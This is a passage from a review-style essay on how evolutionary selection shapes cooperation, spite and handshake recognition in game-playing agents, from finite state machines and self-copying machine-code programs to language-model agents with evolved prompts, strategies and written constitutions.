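Population-based training and many genetic algorithms rank agents against each other. Ranking rewards an agent for harming others only if the harm lowers the scores of agents it is ranked with. In the study by Harper and colleagues, candidates played opponents from a library, not each other. Lowering an opponent's score did not affect the scores of rival candidates, so Schaffer's effect could not arise.

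Spite could arise in Kuan and Salecha's populations of twenty machines, which played each other, if an act took more than 19 points from a partner for each point the machine gave up. The same arithmetic gives a threshold of 49 points for the 50 agents in Wang and colleagues' group games, where an agent gave up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Fining a random member of the population would therefore have improved an agent's standing, but only by about 0.02 points, and the agents also learned from their own points, which fining reduced. These numbers are a reason to look for spite in small populations whose members play each other, but they are not evidence that it evolved in either experiment.

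A developer can also directly reward the difference between an agent's score and its opponent's. Harper and colleagues' software included this option, but they did not use it. They speculated that it might produce *zero-determinant strategies*, which can hold the opponent's score in a fixed relation to the player's own. Knight and colleagues trained a strategy that remembers one round on score difference. The table compares its probability of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round with those of strategies that have the same memory but were trained on other measures of fitness.

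| What selection rewarded | Both cooperated | Only the opponent defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own total score | 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Taking over a population | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score minus the opponent's | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strategy in the first row forgives about half of all defections. The second is grim trigger, the typical result of training for takeover. The third is almost the same as grim trigger but defects without provocation about once in 18 rounds of mutual cooperation. When it plays a copy of itself, cooperation lasts about nine rounds on average, and then both defect for the rest of the match.

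The game and the length of memory are the same in all three rows, so the difference probably comes from the fitness measure. But the comparison is imperfect, because Harper and colleagues' one-round table of fixed moves also became grim trigger when selection rewarded total score.

### Strategies that recognise their own kind

Strategies with more memory took over populations in another way. Knight and colleagues evolved three finite state machines, TF1, TF2 and TF3, in fewer than 50 generations. A machine's fitness was its chance of taking over a population that was initially split evenly between it and one opponent, averaged over 150 opponents.

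TF1 cooperates twice and then defects. If its partner makes the same three moves, TF1 cooperates from then on, unless the partner later defects. With nearly every other partner, it ends up defecting. Against a copy of itself, TF2 cooperates once, defects twice, and then keeps cooperating. The researchers call such an opening a *handshake*, and they did not program one into either machine. TF3, which trained with 1 per cent noise, has no handshake. It cooperates with any cooperative partner and tolerates a few defections before it defects for good.

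A hypothetical, simplified version of TF1 shows how the handshake affects scores. It makes the three opening moves, then cooperates with any partner that has made the same moves and defects against everyone else. Over 200 rounds, two such players score 598 each, only 2 points less than if they had cooperated throughout. Against tit for tat, the handshaking player scores 208 and tit for tat scores 203. The totals in a population of twelve, the size used to train TF1, are as follows.

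| Population | Each handshaking player | Each tit-for-tat player |
|---|---|---|
| 11 handshaking, 1 tit for tat | 6,188 | 2,233 |
| 6 handshaking, 6 tit for tat | 4,238 | 4,218 |
| 1 handshaking, 11 tit for tat | 2,288 | 6,203 |

Handshaking players are almost impossible to invade when they are the majority, but a single handshaking player has very little chance of invading a population of tit-for-tat players. When the two strategies have equal numbers, the handshaking players do slightly better. Training that always started from equal numbers could therefore produce the handshake, while training that started from a single invader would have selected against it.

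The measured results in populations of fourteen fit this pattern. In a population of that size, a strategy with no advantage would resist a single invader 92.9 per cent of the time.

| Strategy | What produced it | Resists a single invader | Rank as a single invader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | Human design, with a handshake | 99.8% | 23 |
| TF1 | Selection for takeover | 99.7% | 46 |
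| TF2 | Selection for takeover | 99.5% | 30 |
| TF3 | Selection for takeover, with noise | 95.9% | 16 |
| 16-state machine | Selection for total score | Below 95.8% | 1 |

The 16-state machine, which had come third in the tournament of 176 strategies, was the best invader. When it started as one player among fourteen, it took over about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a strategy with no advantage. An invader needs to cooperate with other strategies because it mostly plays against them, whereas a strategy that is already common mostly plays against copies of itself and loses little by treating others badly.

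Selection for total score did not produce handshakes, probably because an early defection loses so many points against opponents such as grim trigger. Knight and colleagues point out that a handshake must include at least one defection to be more selective than "always cooperate", and that it is unwise to defect in the first round because some strategies punish that especially hard. TF1 and TF2 both open by cooperating. In the tournament of 176 strategies, each beat more than 135 of its 175 opponents, but neither was among the top fifteen by points.

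These machines recognise a sequence of moves and cannot see their partner's code. TF2 therefore also cooperates with the strategies Fortress3 and Fortress4, which use a similar opening. An impostor that learned the opening would gain little from TF1, which responds to later defections, but it could exploit Handshake, a library strategy that keeps cooperating with any partner that once made the right moves.

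Recognition also depends on both players making their moves correctly. None of the strongest resisters in the study chose moves at random, since a random defection can make a player attack its own copies. The main simulations had no noise, and Knight and colleagues suspect that handshakes may become brittle as noise increases. TF3's lack of a handshake is consistent with this, but TF3 also had fewer states and trained in a smaller population than TF1 and TF2. No simulation included more than fourteen players or more than two strategies at once.

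### Does stability require efficiency?

DiGiovanni and colleagues trace the "secret handshake" argument to a 1990 paper by the economist Robson, long before these machines evolved. The argument starts with a population whose residents score lower with each other than they could. A mutant appears that treats residents exactly as they treat each other but plays the best joint actions with other mutants. It scores the same as residents do against residents and more against its own kind, so it spreads.

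In the teamwork game, for instance, players that always choose an effort of 0.667 earn 0.444 each. A mutant could choose 0.667 against these residents and 1 against other mutants. The mutants would then earn 0.444 with residents and 0.5 with each other.

In 2007, Dekel and others turned this into a general result for games with finitely many actions. If every possible utility function can arise and players can observe each other's, only efficient strategies are stable. An outcome is *efficient* if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. The mutant in their proof has a utility function that assigns every outcome the same value. Every action is then a best response for it, so it can copy the residents' action when it meets them and choose an efficient one when it meets another mutant. This would rule out the moderately altruistic and mildly spiteful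 preferences that Possajennikov had found stable, because both lead to inefficient outcomes.

DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that such a mutant needs a more complicated decision procedure than a resident, since it has to choose between equilibria according to whom it faces. If this complexity lowers its fitness, a single mutant cannot invade players that always take the selfish equilibrium action, for the same reason that a maximizer cannot. The proof assumes this fitness penalty and covers only a single game. For agents that play many games, they only conjecture that a large enough penalty would have the same effect.

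The reply also depends on the mutant being extremely rare. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 in the teamwork game and a fraction *x* of a mutant's meetings are with other mutants. The mutant gains 0.056*x* from these meetings, so it does better than the residents once *x* is above about 1.8 per cent. In a population of 100, three mutants are enough. In a small population, the handshake could pass this threshold by being copied a few times by chance, whereas in a very large one the penalty would nearly always eliminate it first.

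TF1 and TF2 do not settle the dispute, because they started with half of the population and Knight and colleagues did not penalise them for their sixteen states. TF1's handshake also requires it to defect, which provokes many other strategies, whereas the theoretical mutant recognises its own kind before the game begins and imitates everyone else perfectly. The experiment does show that a short evolutionary run can find a handshake when complexity is not penalised and the starting conditions are favourable.

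Efficiency in this argument describes how the members of a population treat each other. A population of TF1 players is almost perfectly efficient, scoring 598 of a possible 600 points per match, but nearly all of them would be hostile to a newcomer that doesn't know the opening.

### Recognising a copy and reasoning about one

An agent could cooperate with its copy without a handshake, by reasoning that the copy will make the same choice. Douglas Hofstadter called this *superrationality*. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, explains it with a version of Hofstadter's donation game. Twenty people who cannot communicate each choose once between cooperating, which gives every other participant $2, and defecting, which gives the defector $5. Each gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect, but whatever the others do, an individual gets $5 more by defecting.

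Suppose a participant treats her own choice as evidence about the others' choices, and believes each of them will choose as she does with probability *q*. She expects $38*q* from cooperating and $5 + $38(1 − *q*) from defecting, so cooperating is better if *q* is greater than about 57 per cent. If the others are exact copies of her in identical circumstances, *q* is close to 1.

Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. *Causal decision theory* holds that an agent should consider only what its action causes. Since one participant's choice has no effect on the others, the theory recommends defecting even against exact copies. Oesterheld favours cooperating but concedes that no experiment can settle the question. If a person cooperates with her copy and does well, a causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway, so defecting would have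 earned her more.

An agent can recognize its partner without this reasoning. TF1 needs three rounds to observe its partner, so it couldn't use its handshake in a game played only once. A superrational agent could cooperate in a single round with a partner it had never observed, if it had some other reason to think the partner reasons as it does. It would also ignore a correct handshake from a partner it knew to reason differently.

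Selection can produce cooperation between copies without either ability. Suppose a developer scores each candidate only in games against its own copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, a candidate that always cooperates then earns 3 points per round, and one that always defects earns 1. Selection keeps the cooperator, which will cooperate even with a stranger that exploits it. To tell the cases apart, a developer could put the agent in a long game with a cooperative stranger. TF1 would defect against the stranger, while the unconditional cooperator would keep cooperating. To test for superrationality, the developer could vary what it tells the agent about its partner in a single-round game.

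The limited evidence on people suggests that superrational reasoning is uncommon. When Hofstadter tried the donation game on twenty acquaintances, fourteen defected. Oesterheld concludes from the participants' explanations that those who cooperated mostly did so for reasons other than superrationality. He also thinks superrationality matters little in ordinary dealings, because we usually have better evidence about what others will do than our own choice provides.

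### Programs that copy themselves

In the experiments so far, a researcher chose the fitness measure and ran the procedure that made the copies. A developer who dislikes TF1's hostility to strangers can change that measure and train again. When programs copy themselves, nobody scores them, and the ones that get copied persist. Fitness is then closer to what it is in animals, and a developer can influence the outcome only through the environment.

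In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) studied such a system. Their simulation begins with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code for a modified Z80, an old processor. In each round, the simulation gives every program 24 units of energy and joins the programs in pairs. Each pair forms a 64-byte loop in which either program can read and change the other's code as well as its own. Executing an instruction uses 1 unit of energy. The program with more energy runs faster. If one has 60 units and the other 20, the first has a 75 per cent chance of executing the next instruction. The simulation then cuts the loop in half and returns both halves to the population. Unused energy carries over to the next round, up to 255 units.

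There is no instruction for reproducing, so a program can copy itself only by writing its own code over its partner's. A person can write a program that does this in 11 bytes, but in the experiment such programs arose from random code.

Jha and colleagues added an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from the partner. The thief receives 80 per cent of what the partner loses, and the rest disappears. If a theft takes 16 units and copying uses 11, the row player's energy changes in one round as follows.

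| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Player doesn't steal** | 13 | −3 |
| **Player steals** | 25.8 | 9.8 |

Stealing remained rare in every setting that Jha and colleagues tried in their main experiment, whether the amount taken was fixed or controlled by the programs. Standard theory would predict that stealing takes over, because the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the programs met at random and could not remember earlier partners.

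They attribute this to theft destroying the energy that programs need for copying. Two thieves run down their shared supply and may stop before either finishes copying. Programs that don't steal build up reserves over several rounds, so they run faster when they meet a thief. In one recorded case, such a program stopped a thief partway through its work and overwrote it.

Jha and colleagues calculated when a program that steals from its partner runs out of units. If it steals with each of the 11 writes it needs, and neither program has reserves, each write uses up 1 + 0.2δ units, where δ is the amount taken from the partner. The pair has 48 units in total, so the thief cannot finish if δ is above about 16.8. This agrees with an experiment without mutation, in which stealing fell sharply when δ rose from 16 to 32.

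Starvation does not fully explain the results of another experiment. Jha and colleagues varied both δ and the efficiency of theft, meaning the share of stolen energy that reaches the thief. They also shortened STEAL to a single byte so that it would evolve more easily. On average, thieves made up 31 per cent of the population at δ = 16, 8 per cent at δ = 24 and 30 per cent at δ = 64. Efficiency made almost no difference. Thieves made up only about a fifth of the population at 95 per cent efficiency, although that gives a thief enough energy to finish copying even at δ = 64. The results also show that suppression can leave a substantial minority of thieves.

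### When copying happens

Jha and colleagues think the rest of the explanation lies in how the programs reproduce. They tested this in a simpler model, where each agent either always cooperates or always defects. Agents with more energy are more likely to copy themselves over their partner. Two cooperators gain 2 units each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. The researchers changed only the order of events.

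| Order of events | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Play, then use the new energy levels to decide who copies | Defectors take over |
| Use the old energy levels to decide who will copy, then play, then copy | Cooperators take over |
| Use the old energy levels to decide who copies, then copy, then play | Cooperators take over |

In the first case, a defector can reproduce using the energy it has just taken. In the second, that energy comes too late to affect which agent copies itself in this meeting. In the third, the winner replaces its partner with a copy of itself before they play, so every game is between two cooperators or two defectors. Copying first therefore creates perfect assortment within each pair, even though the pairs form at random.

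In a further version, agents also inherited the order of events, so this order could evolve. Cooperators took over when mutual defection drained energy or left it unchanged. They kept a substantial share of the population even when two defectors each gained energy. This model makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show which order the machine-code programs followed. Those programs can write, steal and be overwritten in any sequence.

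### Neighbours, unequal energy and joint tasks

Jha and colleagues also placed the programs on a grid and let them interact only with their four immediate neighbours. A program that copies itself on the grid soon has copies of itself as neighbours. Stealing was rare both with and without the grid, so local interaction was not needed to suppress it when energy was the same everywhere. Local interaction did lead to more complex programs that were more similar to one another.

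Local interaction mattered more when some places received much more energy than others. Under these conditions, randomly mixed populations got stuck with simple programs and little energy. On the grid, efficient programs first appeared in the rich areas and later spread to the poor ones.

In another experiment, programs had to get most of their energy by doing sums. Each had its own input number and could add either a fixed constant (the solo task) or its partner's input (the joint task). Two programs received 120 units each if both solved the solo task and 144 each if both solved the joint task. If one solved each task, the solo solver received 168 and the joint solver 48. Although the solo task yielded more energy whatever the partner did, the programs came to favour the joint task. Stealing rose as they developed the longer code needed for the joint task, then declined. Programs on the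 grid solved the joint task more often than those in mixed populations. Joint solutions were much less common when programs had to find their own way of communicating their inputs.

### What counts as cooperation among the programs

Jha and colleagues call a program cooperative if it copies itself without stealing. They acknowledge that such a program isn't harmless, since it reproduces by overwriting its partner. The partner's energy stays in place, but the new copy then uses it. This is a very weak form of cooperation compared with the prisoner's dilemma strategies. Someone who read only that "cooperation evolved" would misjudge how these programs treat a stranger.

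Small changes to the rules can also make stealing common. One variant added an instruction for giving energy away without loss, and programs with more than 128 units no longer received any from the environment. A program above that limit could gain energy only by stealing, or by lending some to its partner, collecting more from the environment and getting the loan back. When the program with more energy always ran first and each theft took 16 units, stealing spread through much of the population. When the rules instead charged each instruction to the program whose memory it used, sharing became common. Neither stealing nor sharing did much to raise the population's energy if chance decided which program ran first.

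Unlike most software, the programs also have unrestricted access to each other's code. A program that couldn't overwrite its partner would have to reproduce in some other way, and Jha and colleagues leave open whether stealing would stay rare under such restrictions.

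## What happens when language-model agents are evolved?

Evolving a language-model agent usually means evolving text that the model reads or writes, such as a one-sentence strategy, a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every task), a list of norms or a program. Selection keeps or discards this text, while the model's weights stay fixed, unlike in fine-tuning with an evolution strategy. People can read the evolved text, as they can read a 64-letter table, but a sentence such as "reward generous partners" doesn't determine a move the way a letter does, because the model has to interpret it. The same model often writes the variants too, so a habit that seems to have evolved may have been in the model from the start.

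### Strategies in one sentence

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve copies of a model play a *donor game*. Each agent starts with 10 units. Each round, the program pairs the agents at random, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give. The other receives twice that amount. The roles alternate for 12 rounds, and no two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor.

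Generosity can still benefit the donor through reputation, a mechanism biologists call *indirect reciprocity*. A donor sees what share of its units the recipient gave away in the previous round, what share that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. The average holding stays at 10 units if nobody gives. If everyone always gives everything, it rises to 15 in the first round and doubles in each of the other eleven, reaching 30,720.

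Before the game, each agent writes its strategy in one sentence, and it receives this sentence again whenever it has to donate. The six agents with the most units survive. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and are told to modify this advice to create their own strategies. The process runs for ten generations.

Vallinder and Hughes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o in five runs each. These models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so their ranking is no guide to current models. Only the Claude populations became more cooperative on average, with cooperation rising in three of their five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent of its units, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum of initial generosity, although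 five runs are only weak evidence for this. Average holdings fell in all five GPT-4o runs, and several Gemini runs improved for a while and then collapsed.

The models differed more when donors could also punish recipients by spending some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents did this in 0.06 per cent of encounters, and their average holdings rose. Gemini agents did it in about 14 per cent of encounters and ended up with much smaller holdings.

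The written strategies explain some of the differences. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation opens by giving 62 per cent. After that, it gives a weighted average of the donations it can see plus 19 percentage points, up to a maximum of 89 per cent. Ignoring small adjustments, copies of this strategy would give each other 62 per cent in the first round, 81 per cent in the second and 89 per cent from the third. A recipient that had given nothing would still get 25 per cent.

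One GPT-4o strategy from the same generation opens with 6 per cent. It gives 7 percentage points more if any donor in the chain gave over 50 per cent and 4 points less if any gave under 25 per cent, but stays between 6 and 42 per cent. Because copies of it never give more than 42 per cent, they never trigger each other's increase and stay at 6 per cent.

These sentences are heuristics because they turn a record of donations into a new donation without comparing outcomes. The Claude strategy includes a clause that raises donations in the final 14 per cent of rounds, which cannot apply because the agents don't know how long the game lasts. Like the untested letters in Axelrod's strings, the clause could survive because selection never acted on it. The researchers also gave each agent an explicit objective in the system prompt, which was to maximise its units after the final round, and told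 it that the best-performing half would survive.

It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from selection. New Claude agents were frequently more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read, and new GPT-4o agents were less generous. The models' rewriting could therefore have pushed the populations in different directions even without selection. There are also signs of selection, since generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of the best Claude run but in only two of the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes say that a rigorous test for biased rewriting would have to compare new agents' strategies against a fixed background population.

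### Selection or rewriting?

Another way to separate the effects of selection from those of rewriting is to remove selection and keep the rewriting. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, with agents that solve arithmetic problems. The agents never deal with each other, so the experiment doesn't test cooperation, but the method would also work for the donor game.

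Each population has twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differ only in their system prompts. An agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500. In another, wrong answers carry no penalty, but the agent pays 1 for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. When an agent goes bankrupt, the model rewrites the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents to create a replacement. In the neutral condition, two agents chosen at random drop out each round, and their replacements descend from randomly chosen parents. The agents never learn the payment rule or their results.

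At the start, the agents got 37 per cent of the answers right and used about 310 tokens per answer. An average agent would therefore lose about 215 units per round in the accuracy market and 210 in the token market, and go bankrupt in the fifth round in either market.

| | Correct answers, round 1 to round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
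| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

About half of the rise from 37 to 94 per cent may have come from the model's tendency to write more elaborate prompts whenever it rewrites one, rather than from selection. The neutral condition, which had no selection, also produced a rise, though with ten runs per condition that could be due to chance. The fall in the token market is clearer evidence of selection, because selection there had to overcome any such tendency. In eight of the ten token-market runs, the entire final population descended from a single founder.

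The evolved prompts are plain instructions, such as "Double-check your calculations" in the accuracy market and "You are a silent calculator" in the token market. Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though wrong answers were not rewarded, because the model calculates better when it writes out its working and selection favoured prompts that stopped it from doing so. Pilgrim and colleagues call accuracy and token use *correlated traits*, which change together because they share a cause. The link between them was already in the model before selection changed the mix of prompts.

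Selecting negotiating agents for short replies could likewise change how the agents treat their partners, even if the developer never scores that treatment. Nobody has tested this, and the effect would be hard to predict from the fitness measure alone. In the donor game, the corresponding control would choose survivors at random while still letting new agents read the old strategies. If Claude populations still became generous, selection would not be the explanation.

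### Newer models in the prisoner's dilemma

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) avoids biased rewriting during selection because the strategies don't change once selection starts. The study applies a method from Willis and others, who had used it on older models, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and a model from the same provider turned them into Python code. The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds with no language model involved.

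Selection acts on the agents' attitudes. In a population of twelve, each agent is aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and in every match it uses a randomly chosen strategy of that kind. As in Knight and colleagues' study, a Moran process without mutation runs until one attitude has taken over. In the noisy conditions, each move has a 10 per cent chance of flipping. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over in 500 simulations with the standard prompt.

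| | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | The same, with noise | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start | The same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without selection | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Without noise, the neutral strategies cooperated with each other and with cooperative ones at least 88 per cent of the time, so most of the remaining noiseless simulations also ended in widespread cooperation.

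Aggression did so badly because it earned little against either kind of opponent. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies averaged 1.08 points per round against its cooperative strategies and 1.02 against each other. The cooperative strategies averaged 3 points with each other and 1.07 against aggressive ones. They cooperated with aggressive strategies less than 3 per cent of the time, so they were reciprocators, much like tit for tat, and gave aggressive players almost nothing to exploit. In a population with four agents of each kind, a cooperative agent averages about 2.26 points and an aggressive one about 1.06.

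Selection acted on three sets of finished strategies, each written by a model on request, so it created none of this behaviour. It favoured reciprocity for the same reasons as in Axelrod's tournaments. The results mainly show how well each model writes a reciprocating or exploitative strategy. When the models criticised and revised their own strategies, the aggressive strategies closed part of the payoff gap in all four cases.

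In the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced aggressive populations in up to 77 per cent of simulations, but these started with eight aggressive agents out of twelve, so aggression would have won 67 per cent of the time without any selection. These simulations also included noise, and their prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. At the opposite extreme, with GPT-5.4 Mini's revised strategies, the cooperative attitude took over in 70 per cent of noiseless simulations that started with equal numbers of each attitude.

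Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model predicts these outcomes better than the model's generation does. But OpenAI's model was the most cooperative of the four, while OpenAI's GPT-4o did worst in the donor game. The two studies used different models and different games, and either could explain the difference. A company's record in one game is therefore weak evidence about how its next model will behave in another. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a later study by Willis and others, with hundreds of agents and a different selection process, in which newer models made outcomes worse for the population.

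### A fair share at any risk

Selection can also act on whole models, as when users replace an agent that earns too little with a different product. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examines this for five models in a *collective-risk dilemma*. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability *p*.

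If each player pays 20, the group reaches the target and everyone keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 20 when the risk, *p*, is below one half. Players who maximise their expected total should therefore pay nothing when the risk is low and reach the target when it is high. In the original experiment with people, half the groups reached the target at a risk of 90 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent.

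In groups of identical models, four of the five models paid about 20 units at every risk from 10 to 100 per cent. Strong caution could explain paying that much to avoid even a small chance of losing everything, but it can't explain paying when the risk is zero, which helps nobody. The table shows what each model paid at zero risk, under neutral wording and under the same wording with an added statement that only the player's own final cash matters.

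| Average payment at zero risk | Neutral wording | With the goal stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The rule "pay an equal share of the target" predicts these models' choices in most of the games better than an as-if utility function with a positive weight on the other players' payoffs. An observer who saw only the high-risk games might fit such a function and conclude that the models care about the group, but it would predict no payment at zero risk. Huynh and colleagues call the equal-share rule a default and stress that their data show the models' choices but not their reasoning. When asked in separate calls which course had the higher expected payoff, three of the models mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, but they still paid about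 the same amount in the game.

But the title overstates the result, because most of the models did react to their partners. When one model played with five scripted partners who paid fixed amounts, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in what four of the models paid, while the level of risk explained very little. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, almost completely stopped paying once the outcome was certain. No model consistently chose the payments that would have earned it the most.

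A small difference in behaviour can decide which model spreads. Qwen3-235B typically contributes 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If it joins five players who each contribute exactly 20, the pool reaches 118 and misses the target. When the risk is 90 per cent, the five players can each expect to keep 2 of their remaining 20 units, and Qwen3-235B can expect to keep 2.2 of its 22. It would have kept 20 if it had contributed 2 units in the last round. In a population of only these six agents, it still does better than the others, as a harmful agent does in Schaffer's small populations. In a larger population, it does worse than players in groups that reached the target.

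Huynh and colleagues measured payoffs in games between every pair of models and used them to calculate the effects of selection. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B. At a risk of 90 per cent, groups then reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if the models had been chosen at random. In a population of thirty, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at medium and high risk, and the switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred at seven or eight agents. The calculations cover only which finished model would spread by imitation, since the models themselves did not evolve. The favoured model also changed when selection was weak or when the researchers left out one of the candidates.

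Whether selection compares individuals or groups also matters when prompts evolve. Huynh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Celiktemel and others in which evolving prompts came to produce defection under individual selection but continued to produce prosocial behavior under group selection. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a similar result with evolved rewards in randomly formed groups.

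### Written norms

Researchers can also evolve one set of rules for a whole group to follow. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) place six agents, split into two teams, on a grid of 36 squares. Each team collects materials for its own building project. Every ten turns, the agent that has delivered the least is eliminated, so two are left after turn 40. Agents can also attack, steal, give materials away and send messages.

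A *constitution* is a list of rules in order of priority, and every agent's prompt includes it. The fitness of a constitution is

0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Productivity is the share of projects completed, survival is the share of agents left at the end, and conflict measures how often agents attack or steal. At most a third of the agents can survive, so the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

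The search started from an adversarial constitution with instructions for agents to sabotage opponents and hoard materials. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, rewrote constitutions based on their scores and also controlled the agents. Three populations evolved separately and exchanged their best members every five iterations, which helps when one population stops improving.

| Constitution | Score | Productivity | Share of actions spent on messages and gifts |
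|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| "Be helpful, harmless and honest" | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules. In order of priority, they tell an agent to:

1. deliver any material its team needs immediately;
2. keep its deliveries above those of the lowest teammate;
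3. gather needed materials when it isn't carrying any;
4. move towards whatever its team is shortest of;
5. give surplus materials to nearby teammates;
6. announce a location only if it has at least two needed resources;
7. avoid attacking or stealing unless another agent has attacked it in the same turn.

Most of these rules are heuristics that specify what to do in a given situation. The second is a competitive goal, since some agent must always be last. An agent following "be honest" would often stop to announce where it had found wood, whereas the first evolved rule made it deliver the wood. Agents that all follow the same rules can also predict each other's actions without exchanging messages.

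The low level of communication is the more interesting discovery, because no term in the fitness formula rewards silence. The formula does penalise conflict, and the model that rewrote the constitutions was given each one's conflict rate. The seventh rule even includes the rationale "Minimizing conflict protects score". Peaceful behaviour therefore reflects what the researchers scored, although they say the search had no explicit guidance toward cooperation.

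Some of the comparisons are less secure. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude designed its constitution with full knowledge of the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without giving the fitness formula. Claude also had only one attempt, while the evolutionary search had up to 30 iterations of feedback. Luck also affected the search. Three runs with a single population reached best scores of 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, and the weakest run got stuck with agents that talked most of the time.

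The productivity figure is also hard to reconcile with the published rules. Six agents that lose a member every ten turns have 180 turns in total. The two projects need 300 units of material, and an agent gathers one unit per turn, so they could collect at most 180 units even if they did nothing else. Either the agents gather faster in the simulation than the paper states, or "91 per cent" measures something other than delivered materials.

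Every agent in these simulations followed the same constitution. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether the constitution still works in a different game or when one team ignores it.

### Programs that share out the work

Code leaves less to interpretation than a written norm. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) used two language models to produce programs for group games. One model writes a Python program that controls every player. The other acts as a researcher, editing the first model's instructions, the feedback it receives and the library of functions it can use. The system keeps an edit only if the resulting program scores higher than the best so far. Selection therefore follows a single line of descent, whereas most program evolution uses a population.

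One of the games is a ten-player version of Cleanup, the game of apples and waste that Wang and colleagues used, except that players lose a point each time they try to clean. Gallego ran the search with two different scores, the group's total points and the points of the worst-off player. The table shows average results when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs.

| Search | Points per step, whole group | Worst-off player's points per game |
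|---|---|---|
| Before any edits | 1.93 | −159 |
| Scored on the group's total | 3.20 | −211 |
| Scored on the worst-off player | 3.16 | 290 |

When the search maximised the group's total, the best program made players with low numbers clean whenever there was waste, so the same players always bore the cost. When it maximised the worst-off player's points, the best program rotated the duty. It divides the game's 1,000 steps into phases of 50 and gives each player a role:

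role = (player's number + number of completed phases) mod 10

Players with roles 1, 4 and 8 clean, each in their own section of the river, while the other seven gather apples in separate strips of the orchard. Roles change between phases, so player 0 gathers in the first phase, cleans in the second, gathers for two more and then cleans again. Every player cleans for 300 steps over a whole game. The group scores about 1 per cent fewer points than it would with permanent cleaners. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less successful at writing such programs, and its groups scored 2.57 points per step when the search favoured the worst-off player, compared with 3.12 when it favoured the total.

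In Gathering, where four players share apples that grow back on a timer, the programs divide the territory. Each player owns the squares it can reach first and heads for the apple there that it can collect soonest, counting both the walk and the wait for the apple to grow back. The group's score rose from 2.04 to 2.49 points per step with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.03 to 2.52 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The division was already fairly equal without a separate search for fairness, because no player in this game has to do work that earns it no points.

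Some of these ideas were already in the researcher model's instructions, which mentioned dividing territory and assigning roles as known strategies. The instructions did not mention rotating duties, which the model proposed in three of the four Cleanup searches scored on the worst-off player's result and in none of the four scored on the total. The other search scored on the worst-off player's result found a different fair arrangement, in which everyone switches between cleaning and gathering at the same time. The objective clearly made the difference, but it may not have done so through selection. The instructions also stated the objective and explained what it meant, so the model could have proposed taking turns before receiving any scores.

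The explicit objective does not appear in the finished agent. The researcher model turned "maximise the points of the worst-off player" into a principle for the programming model, "never assign permanent cleaning roles", and a formula for rotation. The program contains only the formula, so a player that runs it doesn't measure how well off anyone is.

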